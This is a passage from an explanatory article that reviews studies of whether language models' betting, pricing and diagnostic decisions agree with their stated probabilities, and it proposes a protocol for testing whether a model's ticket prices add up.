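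To check that the models could do this, Pal and colleagues first asked them to bet on a fair coin, with a market probability for heads of either 0.25 or 0.75. A model should believe that heads has a probability of 0.5, so the best bet is $100 on the underpriced side with linear utility and $33 with logarithmic utility. They measured how far each bet was from the best one in dollars. The maximum is $200, when a model bets everything on the wrong side. GPT-4o and both Gemini models made the best bet every time. Gemma chose the wrong side in two of its four bets, and the other three models always chose the right side but sometimes bet the wrong amount.

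In the paper's first version, the instructions for the logarithmic coin toss included an example with the wrong bet size. For a belief of 0.15 and a market probability of 0.25, they recommended betting $13.30 on No, but the correct bet is 0.10/0.25 of the money, or $40. GPT-4o and the Gemini models bet correctly anyway, but the error may have misled weaker models about how much to bet. The example did give the correct side, so the side a model chose is a safer measure than the amount it bet.

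On the Metaculus questions, the models did much worse. With logarithmic utility, most models' bets were further from the best bet for their own measured belief than if they had never bet, or had bet as if every question had a probability of 0.5. No model bet more than 79% of the time on the side its measured belief favoured. Strong models, including the GPT models, often bet against their measured belief on more than half of the questions.

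Random variation can explain some of these mismatches. Suppose the probability a model states and the estimate behind its bet vary independently around the same value, each with a standard deviation of 0.10, and that this value is 0.05 above the market price. Each will be above the price about 69% of the time, so the two will favour the same side only about 57% of the time. If the value is 0.20 above the price, they will agree about 96% of the time. But this kind of variation can't reduce agreement below 50%, so the models that usually bet against their measured belief must also have made a systematic error.

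The models' bets were fairly stable. Pal and colleagues found a correlation of around 90% between the sides a model chose with linear utility and those it chose with logarithmic utility. A single belief could therefore explain most of a model's bets, but that belief would have to differ from the one the researchers measured.

A fixed habit, such as always betting on the likelier outcome, could explain the same pattern without any hidden belief. A model that states 0.40 for Yes when the market is at 0.30 should bet on Yes, because the ticket is underpriced by the model's own estimate, even though No is more likely. A model with this habit would bet on No under both kinds of utility. The coin toss can't reveal this mistake, because heads and tails are equally likely.

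Pal and colleagues suspect that two explanations for the gap are both partly right. The methods of measuring belief may miss whatever the model relies on when it bets, or the model may have no fixed level of confidence to measure. The betting prompt also asked the model to form its own estimate before comparing it with the market, so the model may have reached a different probability in that conversation.

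### Searching, backing down and declining to answer

Betting is an unusual task for a language model, so Pal and colleagues also looked at more ordinary actions. They asked trivia questions and offered the models a search tool that would reliably find the answer, to use only if they were unsure. Since "unsure" has no exact meaning, they tested whether a model searched less often as its confidence rose, without setting a confidence level at which it ought to search. They scored this with a rank correlation between confidence and answering without a search, which is 1 if the relationship is perfect and 0 if there is none. Most scores were positive but well below 1, and the scores for Mistral's stated probabilities and Llama's token probabilities were close to 0.

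In another experiment, a user told each model that its answer was wrong. A consistent model should stand by an answer more often when it is confident. GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini were the most consistent, while the Gemini models were no more consistent than the small models. Asking three small models to state their confidence with their first answer made them more consistent, at least when the researchers measured confidence by how often a model repeated the same answer across 100 attempts.

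Good calibration did not guarantee that a model would act in line with its stated probabilities. Across all three kinds of experiment, a model's consistency had an average correlation of 0.51 with its accuracy on the task but only 0.17 with its calibration. Both figures are rough because they come from seven models.

Declining to answer is another way to act on uncertainty. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one costs 9, and declining earns nothing. A model should then answer only if its probability of being right is above 0.90, since

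p × 1 − (1 − p) × 9 > 0

only when p is above 9/10. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) reports that models keep answering when penalties are high and lose heavily as a result. A simple rule that used the models' own stated confidence to decide when to answer would have done much better. The stated probabilities contained useful information, but the models mostly failed to use it.

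A model's stated confidence may also reflect its willingness to act on an answer more than its judgment of whether the answer is right. In *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, Kumaran (2026) asked four models without a reasoning mode to answer a question and report their confidence, then decide whether to give the answer to a user or withhold it. Their reported confidence was more closely related to that decision than to whether the answer was right. So if a model acts in line with its stated confidence, that is weak evidence that the confidence is a good estimate of its chance of being right.

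### Do decisions reveal more than the stated probability?

Pal and colleagues had to specify a utility function to work out the best bet. Yamin and colleagues avoided this in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*. They gave models descriptions of patients and asked, in separate conversations, for the probability of an illness and for a decision to diagnose it, rule it out or defer. They used 200 cases from each of four medical tasks, on heart disease, diabetes, fever and colic in crying infants, and asked about each case five times.

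They start from the idea that a stated probability should include everything the model knows about the outcome that affects its decision. Once a researcher knows the probability, learning the outcome should not help her predict the decision:

P(decision | stated probability, outcome) = P(decision | stated probability).

If a model's stated probability captures all its information about an outcome, someone who knows that probability should not be able to predict the outcome better by also learning the model's decision. Suppose a model states a 0.30 probability of illness for each of 100 patients, 30 of whom are ill, and diagnoses 40 of the 100 as ill. About 12 of those 40 should be ill, along with about 18 of the other 60, which is 30% of each group. If 20 of the 40 are ill and only 10 of the other 60, the model's decisions separate ill patients from healthy ones better than its stated probabilities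 do.

The model can pass even if its stated probability is inaccurate. If 50 of the 100 patients were ill, it would still pass as long as half of each group were ill. A dislike of risk can't make the model fail either. It may change the model's decision at a belief of 0.30, but it gives the model no extra information about which patients are ill.

Yamin and colleagues also require choices to move steadily with belief. With only two options, this means that the model should diagnose illness at least as often when it states a higher probability. Deferring makes this harder to check, because it could become more or less common as the probability rises. The researchers therefore give each option a score d between 0 and 1 for how much more valuable it is when the patient is ill than when the patient is healthy. If q(p) is the share of cases with stated probability p in which the model chooses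 an option, the average score

Σ q(p)·d

over the three options must not fall as p rises.

For example, suppose ruling out illness scores 0, deferring scores 0.5 and diagnosing illness scores 1. If the model chooses these options 70%, 20% and 10% of the time at one level of stated probability, its average score is 0.20. If it chooses them 50%, 30% and 20% of the time at the next level, the average is 0.35, a rise of 0.15. Yamin and colleagues sort the stated probabilities into five groups and use a computer to find the scores that make the smallest rise between neighbouring groups as large as possible. If that rise is still negative, the average falls between at least two neighbouring groups whatever scores are used. A model that moved in equal steps from always ruling out illness in the lowest group to always diagnosing it in the highest would have a smallest rise of 0.25.

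Their third requirement is that the belief should not change with the payoffs. They asked for each probability again after saying they would score the answer by its squared error, a rule that rewards an agent for reporting its true belief. They then compared the change in the answer with how much answers varied when they repeated the standard question.

| | GPT-5, minimal reasoning | GPT-5, high reasoning | DeepSeek R1 | Llama 4 Scout |
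|---|---|---|---|---|
| Improvement in predicting the outcome when the decision is known | 6.2% | 4.9% | 5.1% | 15.2% |
| Smallest rise in average score | 0.052 | 0.063 | 0.112 | 0.074 |
| Variation between repeated answers | 0.110 | 0.089 | 0.091 | 0.097 |
| Change when the scoring rule is announced | 0.108 | 0.070 | 0.095 | 0.218 |

In all 16 combinations of model and task, the decisions contained some information that the stated probabilities did not, but the amount varied widely. Knowing Llama's decisions reduced the error in predicting diabetes by about 30%, while GPT-5's decisions on the same task added almost nothing. The averages for GPT-5 with minimal reasoning and for DeepSeek are uncertain enough that the true improvement could be zero.

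Some of this leftover information could come from imprecise reporting. Repeated answers to the same question had a standard deviation of about 0.10. If a model's stated probability varies around a steadier belief that guides its decisions, the decisions will contain extra information even if the model's average answer matches that belief. A small failure is therefore weak evidence that the stated probability has little to do with the decision.

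Choices usually moved in the right direction. They rose clearly with the stated probability in nine of the 16 combinations, and in six others the data were consistent with choices that stayed level at some point. Only Llama's choices on fever clearly went the wrong way, and the effect was slight. Llama was also the only model whose probabilities changed much more when the researchers announced the scoring rule than when they repeated the question. This is a limited test of whether payoffs affect belief, because the researchers changed how they would score the probability but not what was at stake in the diagnosis.

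The study provides no evidence on additivity, because its prompt asks for the probabilities of Yes and No in the same answer. Yamin and colleagues checked the weighted-average rule from the textile plant example, using the probability of an illness with and without a further fact about the patient. The models usually broke this rule by much more than a statistical model trained on the true probabilities did, and none was consistently best. A model's decisions can fit its stated probabilities even when those probabilities conflict with each other.

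A model may also act consistently on priorities that it describes wrongly. A follow-up paper, *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* (Yamin, Tang and colleagues, 2026), used the same four models and four medical tasks to estimate how heavily each model weighs different mistakes. If a missed illness is four times as bad as a false alarm, a doctor who can't defer should diagnose illness at any probability above 1/(1 + 4), or 0.20. The researchers looked for the weights that best explained each model's decisions, given the probabilities it stated. The decisions fitted these weights to a substantial degree, though not perfectly. But all the models had difficulty describing these weights and adopting different ones on request.

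### One hidden belief behind sixteen answers

Smolin and Wilder ask whether one number can predict all of a model's answers about a case. They used 500 cases from each of three domains: patients who might have chronic kidney disease, players who might secretly be the werewolf in a game of Werewolf, and social science experiments in which one of two conditions might score higher. They asked nine models 16 questions about each case. Three questions asked how likely the claim was, once as a number and twice as a category. One asked for a practical decision, such as whether to screen the patient. The other 12 asked for decisions on stated terms, in three versions that should all lead to the same choice.

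The lowest odds they offered were 2 to 1. A model that accepts this bet gains 2 points if the patient has kidney disease and loses 1 point if not. Declining earns nothing. If p is the model's belief, its expected gain is

2p − (1 − p) = 3p − 1,

which is positive when p is above one third. At a belief of 0.40, the model would gain 0.2 points on average, so it should accept. The bet is equivalent to buying a ticket on kidney disease for a third of its payout.

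A second prompt describes the same choice in terms of errors, with failing to screen an ill patient twice as bad as screening a healthy one. Not screening then has an expected loss of 2p and screening has an expected loss of 1 − p, so screening is again better when p is above one third. A third prompt tells the model to screen if the probability is at least 33.3%. The researchers repeated all three with odds of 4, 9 and 19 to 1, which correspond to thresholds of 20%, 10% and 5%.

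They then assume that each case has a hidden degree of belief, z, between 0 and 1. The probability a model states is a noisy reading of z, and each decision becomes more likely as z rises:

ln(P(yes)/P(no)) = α + β·ln(z/(1 − z)), with β above 0.

The researchers estimate α and β separately for each question. A large β means that the model switches sharply from no to yes as its belief rises. The model's actual threshold is the value of z at which it is equally likely to answer yes or no, which occurs when ln(z/(1 − z)) = −α/β. For the 2-to-1 bet, this threshold should be one third.

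To test this, Smolin and Wilder estimated z for new cases from a model's answers about probability and used it to predict the model's decisions, then did the reverse. They measured how often the prediction put two cases in the right order, which guessing would do half the time. The most capable models scored between 0.8 and 0.95, and weaker models scored much lower. Adding a second hidden number did not noticeably improve the predictions. For the best models, the stated probability alone gave more than 90% of the predictive power of all the other answers together, which makes it a good measure of whatever guides their decisions.

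Weaker models often needed more confidence to act when the prompt called the choice a bet than when it described the same choice in terms of errors or a threshold. This difference had mostly disappeared in GPT-5.6 Terra, the strongest of the three models whose confidence thresholds the researchers show in detail. Its thresholds were also the closest to the instructions. Smolin and Wilder don't call the higher thresholds irrational, since an agent that dislikes risk might behave the same way.

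A model can also form a new belief each time it reasons about a case. Smolin and Wilder had Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2 reason about the same case five separate times, then asked for a probability several times after each piece of reasoning. About half the variation in the probabilities came from differences between the pieces of reasoning. Decisions and probabilities also predicted each other better when they followed the same piece of reasoning than when they followed different ones. Some of the mismatch between separate conversations may therefore arise because the model reaches a different belief in each one and acts on that belief.

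### Why the findings seem to conflict

Pal and colleagues conclude that models often act against their beliefs, while Smolin and Wilder find that a single belief predicts most of what the best models do. The studies tested different models, which explains part of the disagreement. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 are older than GPT-5.6 Terra, and in Smolin and Wilder's results, more capable models give more consistent answers. The small models in both studies did poorly. But capability can't be the whole explanation, because Gemini 2.5 Pro was among the strongest models Pal and colleagues tested and was sometimes less consistent than much smaller ones.

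The tasks also differ. Smolin and Wilder put the relevant facts in the prompt and asked for a yes or a no. On the Metaculus questions, the model had to draw on its own knowledge, compare its estimate with a market price it had not seen when it stated its probability, and choose a side and an amount. A model's forecast about a company's revenue can easily change from one conversation to the next, and if the market price is close to the model's estimate, a small change is enough to make it switch sides.

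The measures of consistency also reward different things. Suppose a model accepts a 2-to-1 bet only when its belief is at least 0.60, although it should accept at any belief above one third. It faces six cases:

| Stated probability | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best choice | Decline | Decline | Accept | Accept | Accept | Accept |
| Model's choice | Decline | Decline | Decline | Decline | Accept | Accept |

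The model makes the wrong choice in two of the six cases, so a comparison with the best bet, like the one Pal and colleagues made, would count it as inconsistent a third of the time. But it states a higher probability in every case it accepts than in any case it declines. Smolin and Wilder let each question have its own threshold, so their measure of prediction would give the model a perfect score, although their separate estimates of those thresholds would reveal the problem. Yamin and colleagues would find nothing wrong, because their tests allow any preferences that depend only on the decision and the outcome.

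The studies are therefore compatible. Capable models are usually more willing to act when they state a higher probability. They are less reliable at acting at the right point, particularly when they have to compare their own forecast with a market. Their stated probabilities are thus a better guide to which patients they consider most at risk than to exactly which bets they will take.

### A bet on one side is not enough

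Smolin and Wilder's bets are all on the claim being true, and the model can only accept or decline them. If it states a probability of 0.40 and declines a 2-to-1 bet, it may be acting on a lower belief than it stated, or it may dislike betting. More bets on the same side can't show which explanation is right. For example, two models could both state 0.40 for A. One acts on a belief of 0.25 and pays exactly what it thinks a ticket is worth. The other has a belief of 0.40 but pays 15 cents less than it thinks any ticket is worth because it dislikes betting.

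| | Acts on a belief of 0.25 | Believes 0.40 but dislikes betting |
|---|---|---|
| Stated probability of A | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Buying price of a ticket on A | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Buying price of a ticket on not-A | 0.75 | 0.45 |
| Sum of the two prices | 1.00 | 0.70 |

Smolin and Wilder's four bets amount to offering a ticket on A at about 33, 20, 10 and 5 cents. Both models would decline the ticket at 33 cents and buy it at the three lower prices. If a researcher offered them a ticket on not-A for 60 cents, the first model would buy it because its lower belief in A raises that ticket's value. The second would refuse because its dislike of betting lowers the value of both tickets.

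The prompts about errors and thresholds provide some indirect evidence. If a model acts at a probability of one third when the prompt mentions screening, but needs a higher probability when it mentions a bet, the word "bet" has probably made it more cautious. But the wording might instead have changed the model's belief, since a model that reasons again in each conversation might estimate the probability differently when it considers a gamble. Pal and colleagues let the model choose either side but require it to bet, so it can't express a dislike of betting by refusing. The model makes only one bet at a given market price, so the researchers learn which side it prefers but not what it would pay for each.

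## What happens when a model sets the prices itself?

No published study seems to have asked a language model for buying prices, selling prices or matching probabilities on both a claim and its negation, so there is little direct evidence on whether a model's own prices add up. The nearest studies use the word "price" for something else. Andrews and Sarkar calculate profits from stated probabilities. *Dutch Books and Money Pumps* (Chadwick, Kahng and Kipper, 2025) also starts from probabilities. According to Andrews's *Revealed Rationality* (2026), it constructs Dutch books against models' incoherent probabilities and money pumps against their circular preferences. An agent that prefers tea to coffee, coffee to juice and juice to tea will pay a little for each swap and end up with the drink it started with. A money pump like this shows that the agent's preferences are exploitable, but not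 whether its prices for a ticket on a claim and a ticket on the negation add up.

*Measuring Coherence in Predictive Models* (2026) defines a "fair price" as the average payoff of a contract under the model's own predictions. If those predictions give A a probability of 0.60, the fair prices are 0.60 for A and 0.40 for not-A. They always add up to 1 because the researchers calculate both from the same distribution. The test is instead whether a model's prices before it receives new information fit the prices it would give afterwards.

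### Choosing one gamble and pricing the other higher

The best evidence on prices that models set themselves comes from the experiment on choosing and pricing gambles posted on LessWrong in May 2026. The experimenter registered the design in advance and made 25,920 calls to Claude Opus 4.7, DeepSeek V4-Pro, Gemini 3 Flash Preview and GPT-5.5. The main part used 28 pairs of gambles, each with one gamble that offered a good chance of a modest prize and one that offered a small chance of a larger prize. An invented example is an 80% chance of $10 and a 20% chance of $40. In separate calls, a model chose between the two gambles, named a selling price for the first, and named a selling price for the second.

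An agent that would rather have the safer gamble should also ask more for it. Let c be the share of a model's choices that favour the safer gamble, and v the share of comparisons in which its price for the safer gamble is higher, with ties split evenly. The inconsistency rate is

c(1 − v) + (1 − c)v.

The first term covers cases where the model chooses the safer gamble but prices the riskier one higher, and the second covers the reverse. If a model chooses the safer gamble in 80% of calls but prices it higher in 35%, the rate is 0.8 × 0.65 + 0.2 × 0.35 = 0.59.

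| | Lowest reasoning setting | Highest reasoning setting |
|---|---|---|
| Inconsistency rate | 48.4% | 30.7% |
| Chose the safer gamble, priced the riskier one higher | 38.9% | 25.4% |
| Chose the riskier gamble, priced the safer one higher | 9.5% | 5.3% |
| Least disagreement the answers allow | 34.2% | 27.1% |

The disagreements don't seem random, although the 48.4% rate is close to the half that two coin tosses would give. Chance would produce both kinds of disagreement equally often, but one was about four times as common as the other. The bottom row of the table gives further evidence. However the experimenter pairs a model's choices with its prices, they must disagree at least as often as the difference between c and v, which is 0.45 in the example. If every answer were a coin toss, ten samples of each would leave c and v only about 0.17 apart on average, roughly half of what the experimenter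 found.

More reasoning seems to have steadied the models' answers more than it brought their choices and prices into agreement. The inconsistency rate fell by 17.7 percentage points, but the least possible disagreement fell by only 7.1. The other 10.6 points of the drop were in disagreement that variation between repeated answers could have produced. All four models improved, Claude the most and GPT-5.5 the least. At the highest reasoning settings, the models also wrote about ten times as much visible text on average, so longer answers may have contributed to the improvement, although Gemini improved without writing longer ones.

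The experimenter also included eight pairs in which one gamble was plainly better. Inconsistency was low on these pairs, which shows that the models could compare gambles. They had trouble when one gamble offered the better chance of winning and the other the better prize.

In the early 1970s, Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic found the same pattern, known as preference reversal, in people. One explanation is that a question about dollars draws attention to the dollar prize, while a choice draws attention to the chance of winning. Models may also have learned the pattern from published accounts of human reversals. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

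Either way, a researcher can't find a model's belief just by dividing its price by the prize. Suppose a model prices a gamble at 90% of its average payoff plus 10% of its prize. The two gambles above are each worth $8 on average, but the model prices the safer one at $8.20 and the riskier one at $11.20. Now suppose the same model prices $1 tickets on red and on green for a draw from an urn of 60 red balls and 40 green ones, and it assigns the correct probability to each color. Its prices are 64 and 46 cents, which total $1.10. The extra 10 cents comes entirely from how the model turns probabilities into prices. If these are selling prices, no trader can exploit them, but a model that used the same formula for buying prices would pay $1.10 for a certain dollar.

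Risk aversion can push the total the other way. The prompt in *Steering Risk Preferences in Large Language Models* (2025) gives the model $100 and asks for the most it would pay to play a gamble with known chances of winning $100, $50 or nothing. A researcher could turn this into a ticket by setting the chance of $50 to zero. But the top prize equals all the model's money, so an agent with the square-root utility described earlier would pay only $43.75 for a ticket at even odds, and its prices for the two sides would total $87.50.

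Models can answer one type of question very consistently and still contradict those answers when asked another type. Andrews cites a 2023 study in which GPT-3.5 divided budgets between two goods in several settings, including decisions about risk. On average, shrinking the budgets by less than 0.3% would have removed every conflict between its choices. Those tests used relatively few budgets and only one format, whereas the preference reversals appeared when the experimenter compared choices with prices.

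### Comparing the two sides

A small game in the blog post *Heuristics when LLMs play a betting game* shows why offering both sides at once is not enough. The game uses a fair die with 1,024 sides. Bet A pays 50 if the die lands on a prime number, and Bet B pays an amount b if it doesn't. The blogger tells a model to maximise its expected winnings and pick a bet without reasoning, then varies b to find the point at which the model switches. If the model believes a prime has probability p, it should be indifferent when 50p = b(1 − p), so

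p = b/(50 + b).

There are 172 primes up to 1,024, so the true probability of a prime is about 0.168. A model betting according to that probability would switch when b was about 10.09. Claude Sonnet 4's switching point implied a probability of about 0.0001. It was still betting on the non-prime when that bet paid about 0.005 and the prime paid 50. When the blogger asked for the probability directly, again without reasoning, every model gave an estimate close to the true value. A habit of betting on the more likely outcome would explain the difference.

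The formula for p assumes additivity. Suppose one model values a 1-unit ticket on a prime at 0.20 and one on a non-prime at 0.80, while a second model values them at 0.10 and 0.40. Both models switch when b is 12.5, because both value the non-prime ticket four times as much as the prime ticket. The game therefore doesn't reveal that the first model's values sum to 1 and the second's to 0.50.

Letting a model divide a budget between the two tickets doesn't solve this problem. Andrews recommends a theorem by the economists Federico Echenique and Kota Saito that identifies when a set of such purchases fits a single set of beliefs and a single risk-averse utility function. For example, suppose an agent with $50 buys 50 tickets on each side when A costs 40 cents and not-A costs 60 cents. When the prices swap, it buys 70 tickets on A and 20 on not-A. It has bought more of A and less of not-A even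 though A became more expensive and not-A became cheaper, so no single set of beliefs and risk-averse utility function fits both purchases. But an agent that gave A and not-A weights of 0.10 and 0.40 would divide its money as if the weights were 0.20 and 0.80, so the test would again fail to detect that the weights add up to less than 1.

A researcher can avoid this by comparing each side separately with a known chance of the same prize. *Rethinking Prospect Theory for LLMs* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2025) used a similar method. Models chose between a lottery with a stated percentage chance of winning and one whose chance was described only by a phrase such as "likely" or "doubtful". The researchers varied the percentage to find where the model chose each lottery half the time. If a model chose the lottery with the stated chance in 40% of trials when that chance was 0.60, and in 70% when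 it was 0.70, linear interpolation gives the phrase a matching probability of about 0.63.

The seven models ranked the 14 phrases in much the same order but gave them different values. The researchers then replaced the numbers in two-outcome lotteries with the phrases, and divided each value by the pair's total because the chances in a lottery must sum to 1. Values of 0.70 and 0.40, for example, become 0.64 and 0.36. This was reasonable for their purpose, but it removes the difference from 1 that a test of additivity would measure. Phrases like "likely" and "unlikely" are also too vague to be exact complements.

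Wang and colleagues' later results also suggest caution about treating a matching probability as a belief. When they replaced numbers with phrases that a model had treated as equivalent, the model's choices changed. Estimates of how it weighed losses and probabilities changed more than estimates of its attitude to risk. Larger models were more consistent, but not completely consistent. The researchers had turned off reasoning in the open models and forbidden the other two to calculate expected values, so the models might do better without these restrictions.

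A model's matching probabilities could be very low for both sides of an unfamiliar gamble. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) offered models a choice between an urn with 25 red and 25 black balls and one with 50 balls in an unknown mixture. Most models chose the known urn almost every time, a much stronger preference than people typically show. But these choices don't show how low the matching probabilities would be. A model that would accept a 49% chance of winning in place of the unknown urn would choose the known urn every time, and so would a model that would accept a 20% chance. If colour made no difference to them, the first model's matching probabilities for red and black would total 0.98 and the second's 0.40.

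### Why prediction markets don't supply the test

Language models already trade against each other in experimental prediction markets, and the prices in these markets do add up. The rules of the market guarantee it. Many of the experiments use the logarithmic market scoring rule, under which an automated dealer sells tickets at prices set by a formula. If the dealer has sold y tickets on Yes and n on No, then

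price of Yes = exp(y/b) / (exp(y/b) + exp(n/b))

price of No = exp(n/b) / (exp(y/b) + exp(n/b)).

The two fractions have the same denominator, and their numerators add up to it, so the prices always sum to 1 and no trader can move one without moving the other. The number b controls how much a trade moves them. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) sets b to 100. At that value, if both prices start at 0.50, a trader who spends about 22.3 on 40.5 Yes tickets raises the price of Yes to 0.60 and lowers the price of No to 0.40.

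Buying a pair never yields a sure profit either. The dealer charges a trader the increase in

C = b·ln(exp(y/b) + exp(n/b)).

Adding one ticket to each side multiplies the sum inside the logarithm by exp(1/b), which raises C by exactly 1. The pair therefore costs 1, the same amount it pays out, even if every trader in the market has incoherent beliefs.

In *Information Aggregation with AI Agents*, Galanis (2026) gave each of three AI traders part of the information needed to settle a yes-or-no question, then let them trade under this rule. In the two easier versions, the median market price of the correct answer was almost 1. In the hardest version it was 0.50, no better than guessing. When newer models traded in the hardest version, fewer markets were confidently wrong and more stayed near 0.50. The prices of Yes and No summed to 1 in all these cases.

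The traders' orders may not add any information to their stated probabilities. In *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture*, each model predicts an answer and states its confidence, and a fixed rule turns that confidence into a bet. The share of its money that a model bets is its confidence minus the price, so a model with $100 that states 0.80 when the price is 0.60 bets 20%, or $20. It never bets on the other answer or sets its own price.

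On Polymarket, real traders set the prices, but the exchange keeps a single list of orders for both Yes and No. *Executable Arbitrage and Market Efficiency in Prediction Markets* (Gebele, Mutzel and Matthes, 2026) explains that buying Yes at a price of p is equivalent to selling No at 1 − p. If one trader offers 60 cents for Yes and another offers 40 cents for No, the exchange turns their combined dollar into one Yes ticket and one No ticket. Anyone who holds one of each can merge them back into a dollar.

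Suppose the highest offer to buy Yes is 55 cents and the lowest offer to sell it is 58. The same orders appear on the No side as an offer to sell at 45 cents and an offer to buy at 42. Someone who buys both tickets immediately pays $1.03, and someone who sells both receives 97 cents. The midpoints, 56.5 and 43.5 cents, sum to exactly a dollar. The 3-cent gap is the distance between the best offers, which may come from different traders, so it doesn't measure any one trader's coherence.

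Prices can fail to add up across separate order books, such as those for the candidates in an election. Gebele and colleagues estimate that traders made $1.12 million from such discrepancies on Polymarket, nearly all of it with a tool that converts No tickets on some outcomes into cash and Yes tickets on the others without waiting for the result. So even where the exchange doesn't force prices to add up, a few profit-seeking traders can move them closer to doing so. Additive market prices are therefore weak evidence about the beliefs of the other traders.

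Individual orders could still be informative. Consider a model whose buying prices are 0.55 for Yes and 0.33 for No. Under the logarithmic rule, it should buy Yes when the price of Yes is below 0.55, and buy No when the price of Yes is above 0.67, because No then costs less than 0.33. Between those prices it should do nothing. By starting the same model at many different prices in separate conversations, a researcher could find both limits and the 0.12 gap between them. Galanis used only three starting prices, 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7, and each trader after the first could learn from earlier trades. On an exchange with an order book, a model's standing offers would reveal its limits more directly. If it offered to buy Yes for 62 cents and No for 48 cents, anyone could exchange a dollar for one ticket of each kind and sell both to the model for $1.10.

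### A design for a complete test

A complete test would have the same model value both sides of a question in several ways and would include gambles with known odds. The protocol below is a proposal.

1. **Write exact complements.** Choose claims for which exactly one side must pay, and state how each will resolve. Use a small prize compared with the money the prompt gives the model, and pay it on the same date whichever side wins. Leave out personal details, which made forecasts less coherent in Andrews and Sarkar's experiments.

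2. **Word each side affirmatively and negatively.** This separates the event from the word "not". For the rainfall claim, the four versions could be:

| | Affirmative | Negative |
|---|---|---|
| A | The total will be more than 50 mm | The total will not be 50 mm or less |
| not-A | The total will be 50 mm or less | The total will not be more than 50 mm |

3. **Ask for stated probabilities, buying prices and selling prices.** For each version, ask how likely the claim is, the most the model would pay for a ticket and the least it would accept to issue one. Don't ask what it would accept for a ticket it already owns, since ownership may change the value. The buying price for A and the issuing price for not-A should sum to the value of a sure payment, as should the other such pair.

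4. **Find matching probabilities through a list of choices.** Offer the ticket against a lottery with the same prize and a known chance of 5%, 10% and so on up to 95%. Using the same prize on both sides removes the effect of risk aversion. Put each choice in its own conversation, vary which option comes first, and estimate where the model is equally likely to choose either. Report any model that switches back and forth instead of giving it a single number.

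5. **Use separate conversations and repeat every question.** Ask each question ten times to reduce the effect of chance variation. Give the model the same role in every prompt, as Andrews advises, because a cautious insurer and a keen gambler need not agree on prices.

6. **Add known-odds controls.** Repeat all the questions for draws from an urn whose contents the prompt states, with odds close to the model's stated probabilities for the real claims. If the urn prices also fail to add up, uncertainty about the odds can't be the cause. The matching probability for a draw from an urn with 60 winning balls out of 100 should be 0.60, which also checks whether the list of choices works.

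7. **Compare familiar and unfamiliar subjects.** Pair claims for which the model states similar probabilities on both sides, such as rainfall at De Bilt and rainfall at an obscure station in Kyrgyzstan. Measure familiarity separately, for example by scoring the model on factual questions about each place. Price each subject in its own conversation, then repeat some of the questions with both subjects in view, since people's prices can change when they see the two together.

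The test takes a manageable number of calls. Each version of a claim needs 30 for the stated probability and the two prices, plus 190 for the 19 choices, so a claim with four versions needs 880. Testing one model on ten familiar claims, ten unfamiliar ones and ten urns would take 26,400 calls, about as many as the LessWrong experiment made to four models. Halving the range of chances at each step, based on the majority of ten answers, would take at most five choices instead of 19 and cut the total to at most 9,600 calls. But a wrong majority early on would send the search into the wrong half of the range, so the full list of 19 choices is safer for models whose choices vary.

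## Do failures to add up come from preferences for familiar subjects or wordings?

Preferences can keep a model's two prices from adding up to 1 even when its beliefs are coherent. Many language models have habits that would do this, such as avoiding unknown odds or changing their answers when a question is reworded. It is harder to show that these habits are preferences, because most of the relevant experiments offer bets on only one side of a claim or always present the options in the same order.

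### What a preference does to the prices

Suppose a model believes A to degree p, and a ticket on this subject is worth an extra c to it, whichever side the ticket is on. It will pay p + c for the ticket on A and 1 − p + c for the ticket on not-A, so the two prices total

(p + c) + (1 − p + c) = 1 + 2c.

The belief cancels out. A model that likes the subject pays more than 1 for the pair, and a model that dislikes it (a negative c) pays less. Its stated probabilities can still add up to 1, because a question about likelihood doesn't involve a ticket. If x is the price for A and y the price for not-A, a researcher can work out both the extra value and the belief:

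c = (x + y − 1) / 2

p = (1 + x − y) / 2.

In an example with invented numbers, a researcher asks a model for prices on a claim about rainfall at De Bilt, a subject familiar to the model, and on a similar claim about an obscure station in Kyrgyzstan. The researcher also asks for prices on a draw from an urn with 52 winning balls out of 100. Each winning ticket pays 1 dollar.

| | Stated probabilities | Buying prices | Total price | Extra value c | Implied belief p |
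|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| De Bilt | 0.52 and 0.48 | 0.54 and 0.50 | 1.04 | +0.02 | 0.52 |
| Kyrgyz station | 0.52 and 0.48 | 0.44 and 0.42 | 0.86 | −0.07 | 0.51 |
| Urn | 0.52 and 0.48 | 0.50 and 0.46 | 0.96 | −0.02 | 0.52 |

The model pays more for both De Bilt tickets, which no coherent belief can explain. The same is true of Heath and Tversky's students, who paid nearly 20% more for tickets on familiar subjects. The urn prices are also slightly low, perhaps because of mild risk aversion, which has nothing to do with either station. Compared with the urn, a De Bilt ticket carries a bonus of 4 cents and a Kyrgyz ticket a penalty of 5 cents.

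Chance could still account for the gap of 0.18 between the two stations' totals if the researcher asked for each price only once. If each price had a standard deviation of 0.05, the gap would be 1.8 times its own standard deviation. If she averaged ten answers to each question, it would be 5.7 times.

Incoherent beliefs could also produce these prices. When pricing a ticket on heavy rain at De Bilt, the model may draw on examples of wet Marches and put the chance of heavy rain at 0.54. When pricing the opposite ticket in another conversation, it may draw on dry ones and put the chance of the opposite outcome at 0.50. The stated probabilities are evidence against this explanation but don't rule it out, because a scale from 0 to 1 may prompt the model to consider the other side in a way that a request for a price doesn't. To check, the researcher can ask which station is more likely to have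 more than 50 millimetres of rain and, separately, which is more likely to have 50 millimetres or less, without requesting a probability or offering a bet. A model that answers "De Bilt" both times has incoherent beliefs, as Fox's participants did when they favoured both a familiar event and its complement.

A preference for a wording can be harder to detect. Suppose affirmative wording adds 3 cents to a price, negative wording subtracts 3 cents, and the model believes A to degree 0.52.

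| | Affirmative wording | Negative wording |
|---|---|---|
| A: more than 50 mm | 0.55 | 0.49 |
| not-A: 50 mm or less | 0.51 | 0.45 |

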